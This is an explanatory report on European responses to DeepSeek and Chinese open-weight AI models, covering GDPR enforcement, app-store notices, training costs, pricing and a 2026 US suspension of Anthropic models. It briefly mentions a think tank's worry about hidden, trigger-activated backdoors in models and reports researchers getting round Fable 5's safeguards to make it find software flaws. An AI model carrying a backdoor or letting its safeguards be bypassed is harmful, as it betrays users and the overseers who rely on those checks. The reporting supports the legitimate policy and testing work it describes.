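# European responses to DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight AI models

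## DeepSeek's app, its downloadable models and the European rules that apply

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company. According to Pajot's *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, Liang Wenfeng, head of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 as a subsidiary of the fund, and it had 143 employees when it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. DeepSeek offered it both as a free service, through its website and phone app, and as a download. Anyone with enough computing power could download the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, and run it without DeepSeek. European regulators moved against the app within days, while European companies, universities and public bodies began using the downloadable model. European law treats the app and the downloadable model very differently,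 and much of the confusion about "banning DeepSeek" comes from failing to distinguish them.

### Why R1 drew attention, and what it cost

In the first two weeks 3.6 million people downloaded the software, according to UODO, Poland's data-protection authority. As investors reacted, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, and many observers had concluded that a Chinese company could not build a model close to the most advanced. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), in *Challenging US dominance*, a brief for the EU's security-studies institute, see R1 as a challenge to that assumption and to the American reliance on ever more computing power for progress.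 They add that DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips and built on published American research. Pajot is more sceptical and sees a clever optimisation of existing techniques, accompanied by doubtful figures.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took the base version of V3, a general model it had published a month earlier, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program then checked which were right by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Training pushed the model towards answers that scored above their group's average and away from the rest. Nobody had to write worked solutions. In the first experimental version, R1-Zero, accuracy on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between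 English and Chinese partway through its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

The widely quoted training cost of about $6 million is for V3, not R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplies 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Nearly all of those hours, 2.664 million, went on the main training run, which took under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek warns in the same passage that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes wages and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek accounts separately, in the R1 paper, for the extra training that turned V3's base into R1.

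The figure of about $6 million is believable as the cost of V3's final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate the chip time from the size of the model and the amount of text, and gets about 2.5 million hours. Its dollar figure is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price for computing. The saving over earlier models was also large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or slightly lower performance, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about eleven times as many as V3. But $6 million would not cover the work that comes before the final run, so a European company would need much more to build its own V3 from scratch.

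### One question, two routes

When someone in Europe types a question into the DeepSeek app, the text, including any personal details, goes straight from their phone to servers in China. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that it does not pass through a European office or subsidiary. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026) names the responsible company as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, registered in China, and confirms that the company collects and stores the data there. DeepSeek also collects users' internet addresses and device identifiers. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and may use it to train its models unless they opt out. The first version of the policy, from December 2024, did not mention where the data went. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, with more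 than a million lines that included chat histories. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has forbidden DeepSeek to process Italian users' data since that month.

Now suppose a tenants' association in Milan has downloaded R1 and put it behind an advice page on its own server. When the tenant types the same question, the association's server computes the answer and sends it back. DeepSeek never learns that she asked, because the weights are a file that can be used without contacting the company.

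Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. DeepSeek is the controller for its app, while the association is the controller for the advice page. The association must have a legal ground for handling a tenant's question, tell the tenant what happens to it, keep it secure and delete it when the law requires. If the association rents a server from a hosting company, that company is a processor and may act only on the association's instructions. Self-hosting therefore stops the flow of data to China but makes the organisation using the model legally responsible for the data.

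A developer can also build its own app that sends each question to DeepSeek's paid platform for an answer. People easily mistake this arrangement for self-hosting. DeepSeek's policy makes the developer the controller of its users' data, so users of an Italian developer's app would deal with an Italian controller even though their questions were still sent to China.

Self-hosting the full R1 also takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The model has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 670 gigabytes even at one byte each. It needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek also published smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning. Someone who runs "DeepSeek" on a laptop is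 probably running one of these.

The MIT License lets anyone use, change and sell R1, but the model is not open source in the full sense. Bômont and Rühlig call it open-weight because DeepSeek withheld its complete training data and code. Meinhardt and colleagues list R1's code and architecture as open, but note that many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose makers also share the training data and the code for every stage of training, which is rare. A host in Milan can run R1, adapt it and keep its copy permanently, but cannot rebuild the model or check what text, and whose personal data, went into it. The weights also reflect some of DeepSeek's choices, including political censorship.

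### The GDPR rules

DeepSeek at first claimed that European law did not apply to it. Christakis reports that every authority that considered the claim rejected it, which is unsurprising given the text of the regulation. Under Article 3(2), the GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, or monitors their behaviour there. A website that Europeans can open is not enough to count as offering services; there has to be some sign that the company intends to serve them. The article covers DeepSeek as the operator of a chatbot. It gives authorities a much weaker basis for action where DeepSeek has only published a model for download, because the company does not process what users type into copies run by others.

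A foreign company that Article 3(2) covers must, with narrow exceptions, name a representative in the EU under Article 27. The representative is a contact point for users' requests and authorities' letters. DeepSeek named one only in late May 2025, four months after R1 came out, and now uses the firm Prighter. The appointment makes correspondence easier, but it gives European regulators no more access to DeepSeek's servers, its money or the people who run it.

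DeepSeek does not have a single EU data protection regulator to deal with. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, a company with establishments in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to the authority in the country of its main establishment. This is why Ireland's authority leads on Google and Meta, and why authorities elsewhere with a complaint about them must usually go through it. An establishment means a real and stable presence, such as a subsidiary or a branch, and a representative does not count as one. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025), so it has no lead authority, and each national authority keeps its ordinary power to act on its own territory. Any of them can act immediately without asking the others, but its decision binds DeepSeek only in that country, so authorities elsewhere have to bring their own cases.

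Such an authority's strongest power to stop a service comes from Article 58(2)(f), which lets it restrict processing temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban. The order is addressed to the controller, and a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The order does not by itself oblige Apple or Google to remove an app, or internet providers to block a site. An order against DeepSeek's processing also does not affect the tenants' association, because the association's server does no processing for DeepSeek.

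The remaining rules, in Chapter V of the GDPR, allow personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on set conditions. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The Commission has made one for Japan but not for China. Without one, Article 46 requires safeguards, most often a standard contract in which the recipient promises protection at the European level. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the sender must also check that the recipient can keep that promise under the destination country's law. This is the hard part for China, where Bômont and Rühlig point to an intelligence law that requires companies and individuals to cooperate with the security services.

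The tenant's question may not be a "transfer" in this sense, though. The Berlin commissioner treated the flow of app users' data to China as an unlawful transfer, but Christakis thinks that label is wrong. Guidelines 05/2021 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set three conditions that a transfer must meet: the sender is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, it passes the data to another controller or processor, and that recipient is outside the European Economic Area. A tenant who types her own story into an app is neither a controller nor a processor. In the Board's first example, a foreign company collects data directly from people it serves in the EU, and the Board concludes that Chapter V does not apply.

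That seems right for the first step, from her phone to DeepSeek, but it is less clear for later steps. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR under Article 3(2), so when it passes her data to a separate company in China, such as a service provider, all three conditions for a transfer appear to hold. The Berlin press release refers to Chinese data processors, and DeepSeek's own policy has said since February 2025 that the flow may be either "direct provision" or a transfer. When the developer in Italy passes users' questions to DeepSeek's platform, that is much more clearly a transfer.

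The case against the app does not depend on this point. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the longer study by Christakis and Pankaj Raj, finds five recurring concerns among regulators: poor information for users, data flows to China, training on personal data without a clear legal basis, weak protection of children, and the missing representative. Only the data flows to China involve Chapter V, and the authorities could rely on the general duty of security in Article 32 for those instead.

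### The Chinese model families in use in late 2026

R1 is now an old model, and DeepSeek is one of several Chinese developers whose weights Europeans download. The other main model families are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM (Zhipu calls itself Z.ai abroad). Each developer decides whether to publish the weights for each release, and in the autumn of 2026 their decisions differed.

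DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and publishes its weights under the MIT License. The model has 552 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion at a time to process input and 16 billion to generate output. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists an October update, V4.1 Flash 1017. On 14 September, DeepSeek began answering every request for its larger V4-Pro model with V4.1-Flash, pending a V4.1-Pro. Customers using V4-Pro on its platform therefore changed models on a date DeepSeek chose, while anyone hosting their own copy of the weights can decide when to change.

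Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the company's own licence rather than a standard one, so a business has to read the terms before using the model. The licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required very large commercial users to credit the model.

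By contrast, Alibaba's largest model, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November as a paid service only, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Its August predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, can still be downloaded, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). In early December Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model of the same generation as Qwen4-Max, which it designed for local use (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

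GLM gained wide notice in June, when GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). Its successor, GLM-5.4, reached all subscribers to Zhipu's coding service on 23 November, but without downloadable weights. Zhipu says it plans to release them "responsibly" (Yicai, 2026, *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*) but has given no date.

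## How data-protection authorities acted against the DeepSeek app

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025, two days after first writing to the company. Authorities in about a dozen other European countries asked questions, received complaints or warned the public. Berlin's authority tried to get the app removed from Apple's and Google's stores. DeepSeek met some of the demands, but it still collects Europeans' data and stores it in China.

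### Italy, 28 to 30 January 2025

The Garante wrote on 28 January to the two companies behind the chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek. According to its press release, *IA* (2025), it asked which personal data the companies collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal ground, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what data they used to train the model. If they had scraped personal data from websites, they had to explain how they informed the people concerned, including those who had never signed up. The companies had 20 days to answer.

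DeepSeek replied the next day and left the main questions unanswered. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to the GDPR.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in. It carried a notice that registration might be slow because of "large-scale malicious attacks". The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

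That conclusion is probably right, though the order does not cover the signs of intent that normally separate offering a service from merely having a website. In DeepSeek's favour, its terms of use were in English, and it later told Italy's competition authority that it had never advertised in Italy. But it had put its app in the Italian app stores and withdrew it only after the Garante wrote to it.

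The Garante found several breaches in DeepSeek's privacy policy, which existed only in English and left out information that Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require. Article 6 requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and the Garante treated the policy's failure to give one for each use as a breach. Without this information, people cannot properly exercise their rights under Chapter III, such as the right to see or delete their data, so the Garante found a breach of that chapter too. DeepSeek's evasive reply breached the duty to cooperate with authorities under Article 31, and the company had not named an EU representative, which Article 27 requires. The Garante also held that storing the data in China breached the duty of security in Article 32.

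Parts of the order are thinly argued. A policy's failure to state a legal ground does not prove that the company lacks one. The order has only one sentence on security, which does not identify any missing safeguard or mention the open database that Wiz found the same month. The findings that DeepSeek had no representative and published its policy only in English are much harder to dispute.

The Garante's order does not rely on the GDPR's rules for third-country transfers. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* notes that the Garante expressed no view on them, although China has no adequacy decision. The Garante thus avoided the dispute that Berlin's authority later faced.

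The ban is a "definitive" limitation under Article 58(2)(f) and took effect when DeepSeek received it. "Definitive" here means that the ban has no end date. The Garante opened a full inquiry at the same time, and the order leaves room for further decisions once the inquiry is over. The Garante has used milder limitations in other cases. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. In 2025 it imposed a provisional limitation on the operator of Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people. The Garante may have treated DeepSeek more harshly because the company denied that European law applied to it, but it cited only urgency in the order.

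DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court. Ignoring the order can bring a fine under the GDPR and a criminal penalty under Italy's privacy code, neither of which is easy to enforce against people and money in China.

### What the ban changed in practice

DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian app stores before the Garante issued the order, but its website kept working. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months into the ban, officials of Italy's competition authority (AGCM) typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into the chatbot and received a friendly reply in Italian. They also asked it about Pythagoras' theorem. The authority recorded the exchange in its own case against DeepSeek to show that the chatbot was not a search engine (AGCM, 2025).

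The Garante has not published an outcome to its inquiry. The ban was still in force in January 2026, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*. In July 2026, the press summary of the Garante's annual report (*Relazione sull'attività 2025*) mentioned the ban but no outcome or fine. A long silence is not unusual, since the Garante took 21 months after banning ChatGPT to fine OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome has since annulled that fine.

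AGCM opened its case on 2 April 2025 because it suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models produce. DeepSeek's existing warnings were brief and in English. The one under the text box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", appeared in English even when someone wrote in Italian, and answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance carried a similar line.

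This time DeepSeek engaged with the authority, asking to see the file in August, attending a hearing in September and offering commitments, which it revised twice. It promised a permanent warning in Italian under the typing box, another on the sign-up page and a third in answers on sensitive subjects. It also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian and to work on reducing hallucinations through cleaner training data, further training and better use of outside sources. On 16 December AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and could be fined up to €10 million if it did not.

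The commitments in AGCM's settlement assume that DeepSeek will keep serving people in Italy, although the Garante has forbidden it to process their data. AGCM's decision does not mention the Garante's order. DeepSeek also promised to show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address. If it can recognise those addresses, it could also block most users in Italy, which is roughly what complying with the Garante's order would involve.

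### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Each German federal state has its own data-protection authority for businesses. Several of them began a coordinated check of DeepSeek in February 2025, at first to find out whether it had an EU representative. On 6 May, the office of Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove the app from German stores, stop transferring personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, but DeepSeek refused.

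On 27 June, Berlin's data-protection authority reported the DeepSeek app in Apple's and Google's stores to the two companies as illegal content. It said the service behind the app broke Article 46 of the GDPR, on safeguards for data transfers. It filed the report under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report content as illegal and obliges the platform to review the report and decide. Such reports typically concern hate speech or counterfeit goods. The authority coordinated the step with its counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the federal agency that enforces the DSA in Germany.

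heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that breaches of the GDPR normally lead to fines and that a block would have been new. Berlin has not said in its press release or annual report why it chose a notice over a fine. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, calls the notice a pragmatic way to tackle serious breaches by combining the EU's digital laws. Berlin probably chose it because DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU from which to collect a fine, and because a fine alone would not have stopped the data flow. Apple and Google, by contrast, run their European stores through Irish companies that cannot ignore EU law.

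Apple and Google were free to refuse to block the app, and both did, according to the annual report, which does not give their reasons. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) quotes Google as saying that it did not intend to remove the app, at a time when Apple had not yet responded. Berlin announced that it would file a complaint with the companies under Article 20 of the DSA, which lets people who report content contest the platform's decision. If that failed, it might go to a dispute-settlement body under Article 21. Such a body cannot impose a binding solution, so even this step, the last Berlin has mentioned, would leave the decision with Apple and Google. No published result of the complaint has been found.

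The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises law professor Christakis's objections to both parts of Berlin's case. He first argues that Berlin relied on the wrong rule, because data that users send straight to China is not a "transfer". On this view, the Garante's use of Article 32 was more precise.

Berlin's data-protection authority says in its annual report that DeepSeek could not show adequate protection when it passed data on to Chinese processors. Passing data on in this way can count as a transfer. The authority does not name the processors, but in April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent the content of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had blocked new transfers of this kind from 10 April. It is not known whether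 European users' prompts were also sent to the company, or whether they still were when Berlin acted. Berlin's claim is therefore defensible, but it depends on facts that the authority has not made public.

Christakis also objects that a notice is the wrong instrument, because it does not compel removal and leaves two private companies to judge a difficult question of data-protection law. If authorities in different countries sent their own notices, the same app could also be treated as illegal in one member state and lawful in another. Christakis proposes that authorities first use their powers under the GDPR. As a last resort against a company that has no EU base and will not cooperate, they could use Article 9 of the DSA to issue a binding order, which the recipient can challenge in court.

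The DSA's wording gives Berlin some support. Its definition of illegal content covers information that breaks the law only through its connection with an unlawful service, and an app listing arguably fits. But under Article 16(3), a notice makes a platform aware of illegal content, and so exposes it to liability, only if a careful platform could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Specialists disagree about whether DeepSeek's data flows are transfers at all, so Apple and Google took little risk in refusing to act on Berlin's notice.

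Christakis's alternative also has a problem, because Article 9 sets out what an order to a platform must contain, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers apply to controllers and processors, and Apple is neither when someone chats with DeepSeek. It would have been simpler for Berlin to issue DeepSeek a binding order first, as Italy did. Berlin's published account mentions a request to DeepSeek but no such order. With one, Berlin could have shown Apple and Google a formal finding of illegality instead of only its own legal argument.

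### Ireland, Belgium, France and the Netherlands

Four other authorities took up DeepSeek within a week of the Garante's first letter. *DeepSeek One Year Later* gives the following details.

| Country | What prompted it | What the authority asked or examined | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Apparently the authority's own initiative | How DeepSeek processes the data of people in Ireland | 29 January |
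| Belgium | A complaint by the consumer organisation Testachats, partly about weak protection of minors | Not disclosed; the authority reportedly opened a formal investigation | Complaint 29 January, investigation 30 January |
| France | Apparently the authority's own initiative | How the system works and what risks it poses to personal data | 30 January |
| Netherlands | Concern that chats and uploaded documents end up on servers in China | Storage and transfer of personal data in China | By 3 February |

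No published result was found for any of the four countries. The Belgian authority confirmed that it had received the complaint but declined to say more. In Ireland, Christakis and Raj could find no public information on what followed the request. Some of these authorities may have received answers or dropped the matter without announcing it, but people in the four countries have no official finding on whether the app is lawful.

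Several authorities warned users directly. Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch authority, warned that people who upload documents about others may be sending those people's data to China without their knowledge. Poland's authority advised "extreme caution", and Lithuania's told residents to avoid the app or at least keep sensitive data out of it. Luxembourg's also advised against installing the model or its configuration files on computer systems. Privacy law gives little support for avoiding installation, since a self-hosted model sends nothing to DeepSeek, though there may be security reasons for it. Christakis and Raj see the warnings as a legitimate but imperfect substitute for enforcement, because they leave users to manage the risk. Some governments also banned the app from officials' devices for security reasons.

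The authorities coordinated through the European Data Protection Board. On 12 February 2025 the Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and called for a "quick response team" for urgent cases. The announcement did not name DeepSeek. The task force helps authorities share information and align their approach, but each still makes its own decisions, and Christakis and Raj report no joint finding on DeepSeek from it. The authorities remained far apart, with Italy imposing a ban, Berlin issuing a notice and others staying silent.

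### The Greek order and DeepSeek's EU representative

Greece's data-protection authority got DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, asked the authority on 30 January to investigate, and the authority opened a case a week later. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling ordering DeepSeek to make the appointment. On 28 May DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities get faster results by enforcing duties that a company has either met or not met than by opening broad inquiries into how it handles data.

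Meeting the Greek demand also took little effort, as did most of the changes DeepSeek made in Europe. On 14 February, two weeks after the Italian ban, it published a new privacy policy with a section for European users that listed its legal grounds for using data, set out users' rights and disclosed that data was stored in China. On paper, the new policy and the representative dealt with much of what the Garante had objected to.

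DeepSeek cooperated much more fully in South Korea. It admitted early on that it had neglected Korean law, and in mid-February it suspended new downloads at the regulator's request. It then added an age check and a way to opt out of training, and the app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's reputation, since it had once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and partly to how much DeepSeek valued the Korean market. They also say that a company of fewer than 200 people may have struggled to deal with so many authorities at once.

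What the regulators demanded probably mattered too. The Korean measures that Christakis and Raj describe did not require DeepSeek to move its servers out of China, and neither did the Greek ruling or the Italian commitments on hallucinations. Italy's Garante and Berlin's data-protection authority objected to the handling of data in China. Christakis finds that DeepSeek has taken no meaningful steps to address this objection and offers European users no way to keep their data outside China.

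## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American suppliers

The dispute over DeepSeek's app does not affect European companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. The political case for such models is mostly that European companies rely heavily on American AI services, whose owners can raise prices, withdraw a model or, if their government orders it, stop serving foreigners.

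### The Economist's case and cep's reply

The Economist argued for adopting Chinese models in a January 2026 editorial, *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*. According to a summary by Századvég, a Hungarian think tank, the magazine considered the models nearly as good as the best American ones and good enough for most practical purposes. It said companies could run them cheaply on local servers, making them less dependent on one supplier, and that the models would give Europe a fallback if it lost access to American technology. The Economist accepted that Europe's best option might be to build up its own AI industry, but thought Europe was unlikely to lead in making models and was better placed to apply them, especially in manufacturing.

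The claim about quality has held up fairly well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It finds that either kind is adequate for software tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models have the advantage on longer ones.

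Within days of the editorial, Küsters replied for cep, a German think tank, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*. He warned that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model, which a trigger might activate years later, and that Chinese censorship shapes the training data. Both concerns apply even when the model runs in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that two EU agencies are now testing Chinese open models. Küsters also argued that European companies do not need Chinese models, because models from the French developer Mistral are good enough for most industrial uses and small models tuned for one task often beat large general ones. His point about small models is a good one, but it doesn't favour European models, since a company can tune a small Qwen model too.

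Küsters accepted that Chinese models offer insurance against an American cut-off, but said Europe would face a similar risk from China in a crisis over Taiwan. The two risks are less alike than he suggests. Washington can order an American company to switch off a service, whereas Beijing could stop the next release of a model but could not disable a copy already on a European server, unless the developer had hidden a backdoor in it.

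### The American cut-off of June 2026

Five months later, a US government order tested the insurance argument. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyber-defence. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's staff. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

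The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had already approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while partners abroad were still waiting.

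The European Commission's first objection to the US export controls on Anthropic, made by spokesman Thomas Regnier on 14 June, was that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Commission then negotiated with the White House. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only days before the order, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). When Britain asked for an exemption, the White House told it there was "zero chance". The Commission's cybersecurity plan in July still relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

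In *Accès à Fable 5*, a question to the government in the French parliament, the deputy Paul Midy asked how the French would react if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Donald Trump. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, found the comparison apt and pointed to €650 million of extra state investment in research, infrastructure and companies. Answering another deputy, Albertini, in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, Lescure called the order a thunderclap but said it had also deprived American companies of the model. He added that France's domestic intelligence service would replace the American software firm Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision.

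None of these officials proposed turning to China. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, describes the order as the first real use of a "kill switch" against advanced AI models. It warns against relying too much on either American or Chinese models and calls for Europe to develop its own.

The episode showed that Washington will cut off allies without notice, and it does not look like a one-off, since the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But the cutoff was a mild test. Albertini told parliament that tools in use all over Europe had stopped working overnight, but they had existed for only three days, and customers could go back to the Anthropic models they had used the week before. A Chinese open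 model would have been a reasonable substitute in most office work or programming, but much less useful to a security agency that wanted Mythos 5 for its unusual skill at finding software flaws.

### Who has switched, and how much they use

Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, switched from OpenAI to Mistral in May 2026. In October it replaced Mistral with a group of open-weight models that includes Qwen, GLM and Kimi (TechNode, *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral's quality was disappointing and a full year behind its competitors, and that its servers were often overloaded (interview relayed by 杨, *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*, 2026). Ecosia now gets the Chinese models through Melious, a European AI platform, and Kroll says they perform better at half the cost.

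Kroll gave two further, weaker reasons. He disliked the large share of nuclear power in French electricity, an objection that Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, found bold from a German company, given Germany's own energy mix. He also said that Mistral was not truly sovereign because it depends on international investors, but by that standard Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are no better. His argument works only if sovereignty means control over where a model runs and who runs it, regardless of who made it.

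In August 2026 Mistral began selling access to a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, having previously hosted only its own models. Techzine reports that GLM runs on the same infrastructure as Mistral's models, with the same regional controls and service commitments. According to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), the company serves it unmodified. Customers can therefore use a Chinese model under a contract with a French company. Mistral probably loses less by offering GLM than it seems to, since customers who want the model could otherwise get it from another host.

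These are companies' own accounts, and they don't show how much work the Chinese models do. Spending data suggests more modest use. Ramp, an American company, tracks its business customers' spending. Among those that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026). Most of these businesses are American, and the platforms also serve models from outside China. An analysis carried by Euronext reports rising use of open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to different models. It finds that companies send simple tasks to cheap models and keep expensive ones for complex work such as coding, so a company that has adopted a Chinese model may still spend most of its AI budget on American ones.

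Neither source gives separate figures for Europe. Both also leave out self-hosting, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines pays no platform and sends no requests through a marketplace. Download counts would not measure this use, since one download can serve a whole company or go unused.

### A monthly bill

AI suppliers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Suppose a company's models read 1 billion tokens a month and write 200 million. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model in early 2026, with Zhipu's models. The prices for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 come from Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, and the price for GLM-5.2 on Mistral's platform comes from Tabbit, a software site.

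| Model and host | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10,000 |
| GLM-5.2, Mistral | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,280 |
| GLM-5, Zhipu | $1.00 | $3.20 | $1,640 |

With Mistral as host, the Chinese model costs 77% less than the American one. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so a buyer today would pay different prices. The bills are also based on each model using the same number of tokens for the same job. A cheaper model saves less if it writes out more of its reasoning or needs a second attempt.

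The saving is smaller at the top of the range. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower. At the other end, Zhipu announced prices in August of $0.15 and $0.50 for GLM-5.3-Flash, which would reduce the example bill to $250. Those prices apply on Zhipu's own platform, which means sending data to a Chinese company. Ecosia says it halved its costs, but it was replacing Mistral rather than an American supplier.

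Running the model on one's own hardware makes sense only for heavy users. Hugging Face says GLM-5 needs at least eight Nvidia H200 chips, which a company with a monthly bill of $2,280 has no reason to buy. Most businesses that want a large Chinese model in Europe will rent it from a host.

### Computing power

Europe has few of the chips needed to host AI models. The EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, against about 75% for the United States, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the European Commission by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. If many companies moved at once from American services to models hosted in Europe, the hosts would struggle to serve them. Switching to European models would not help, since they need chips too.

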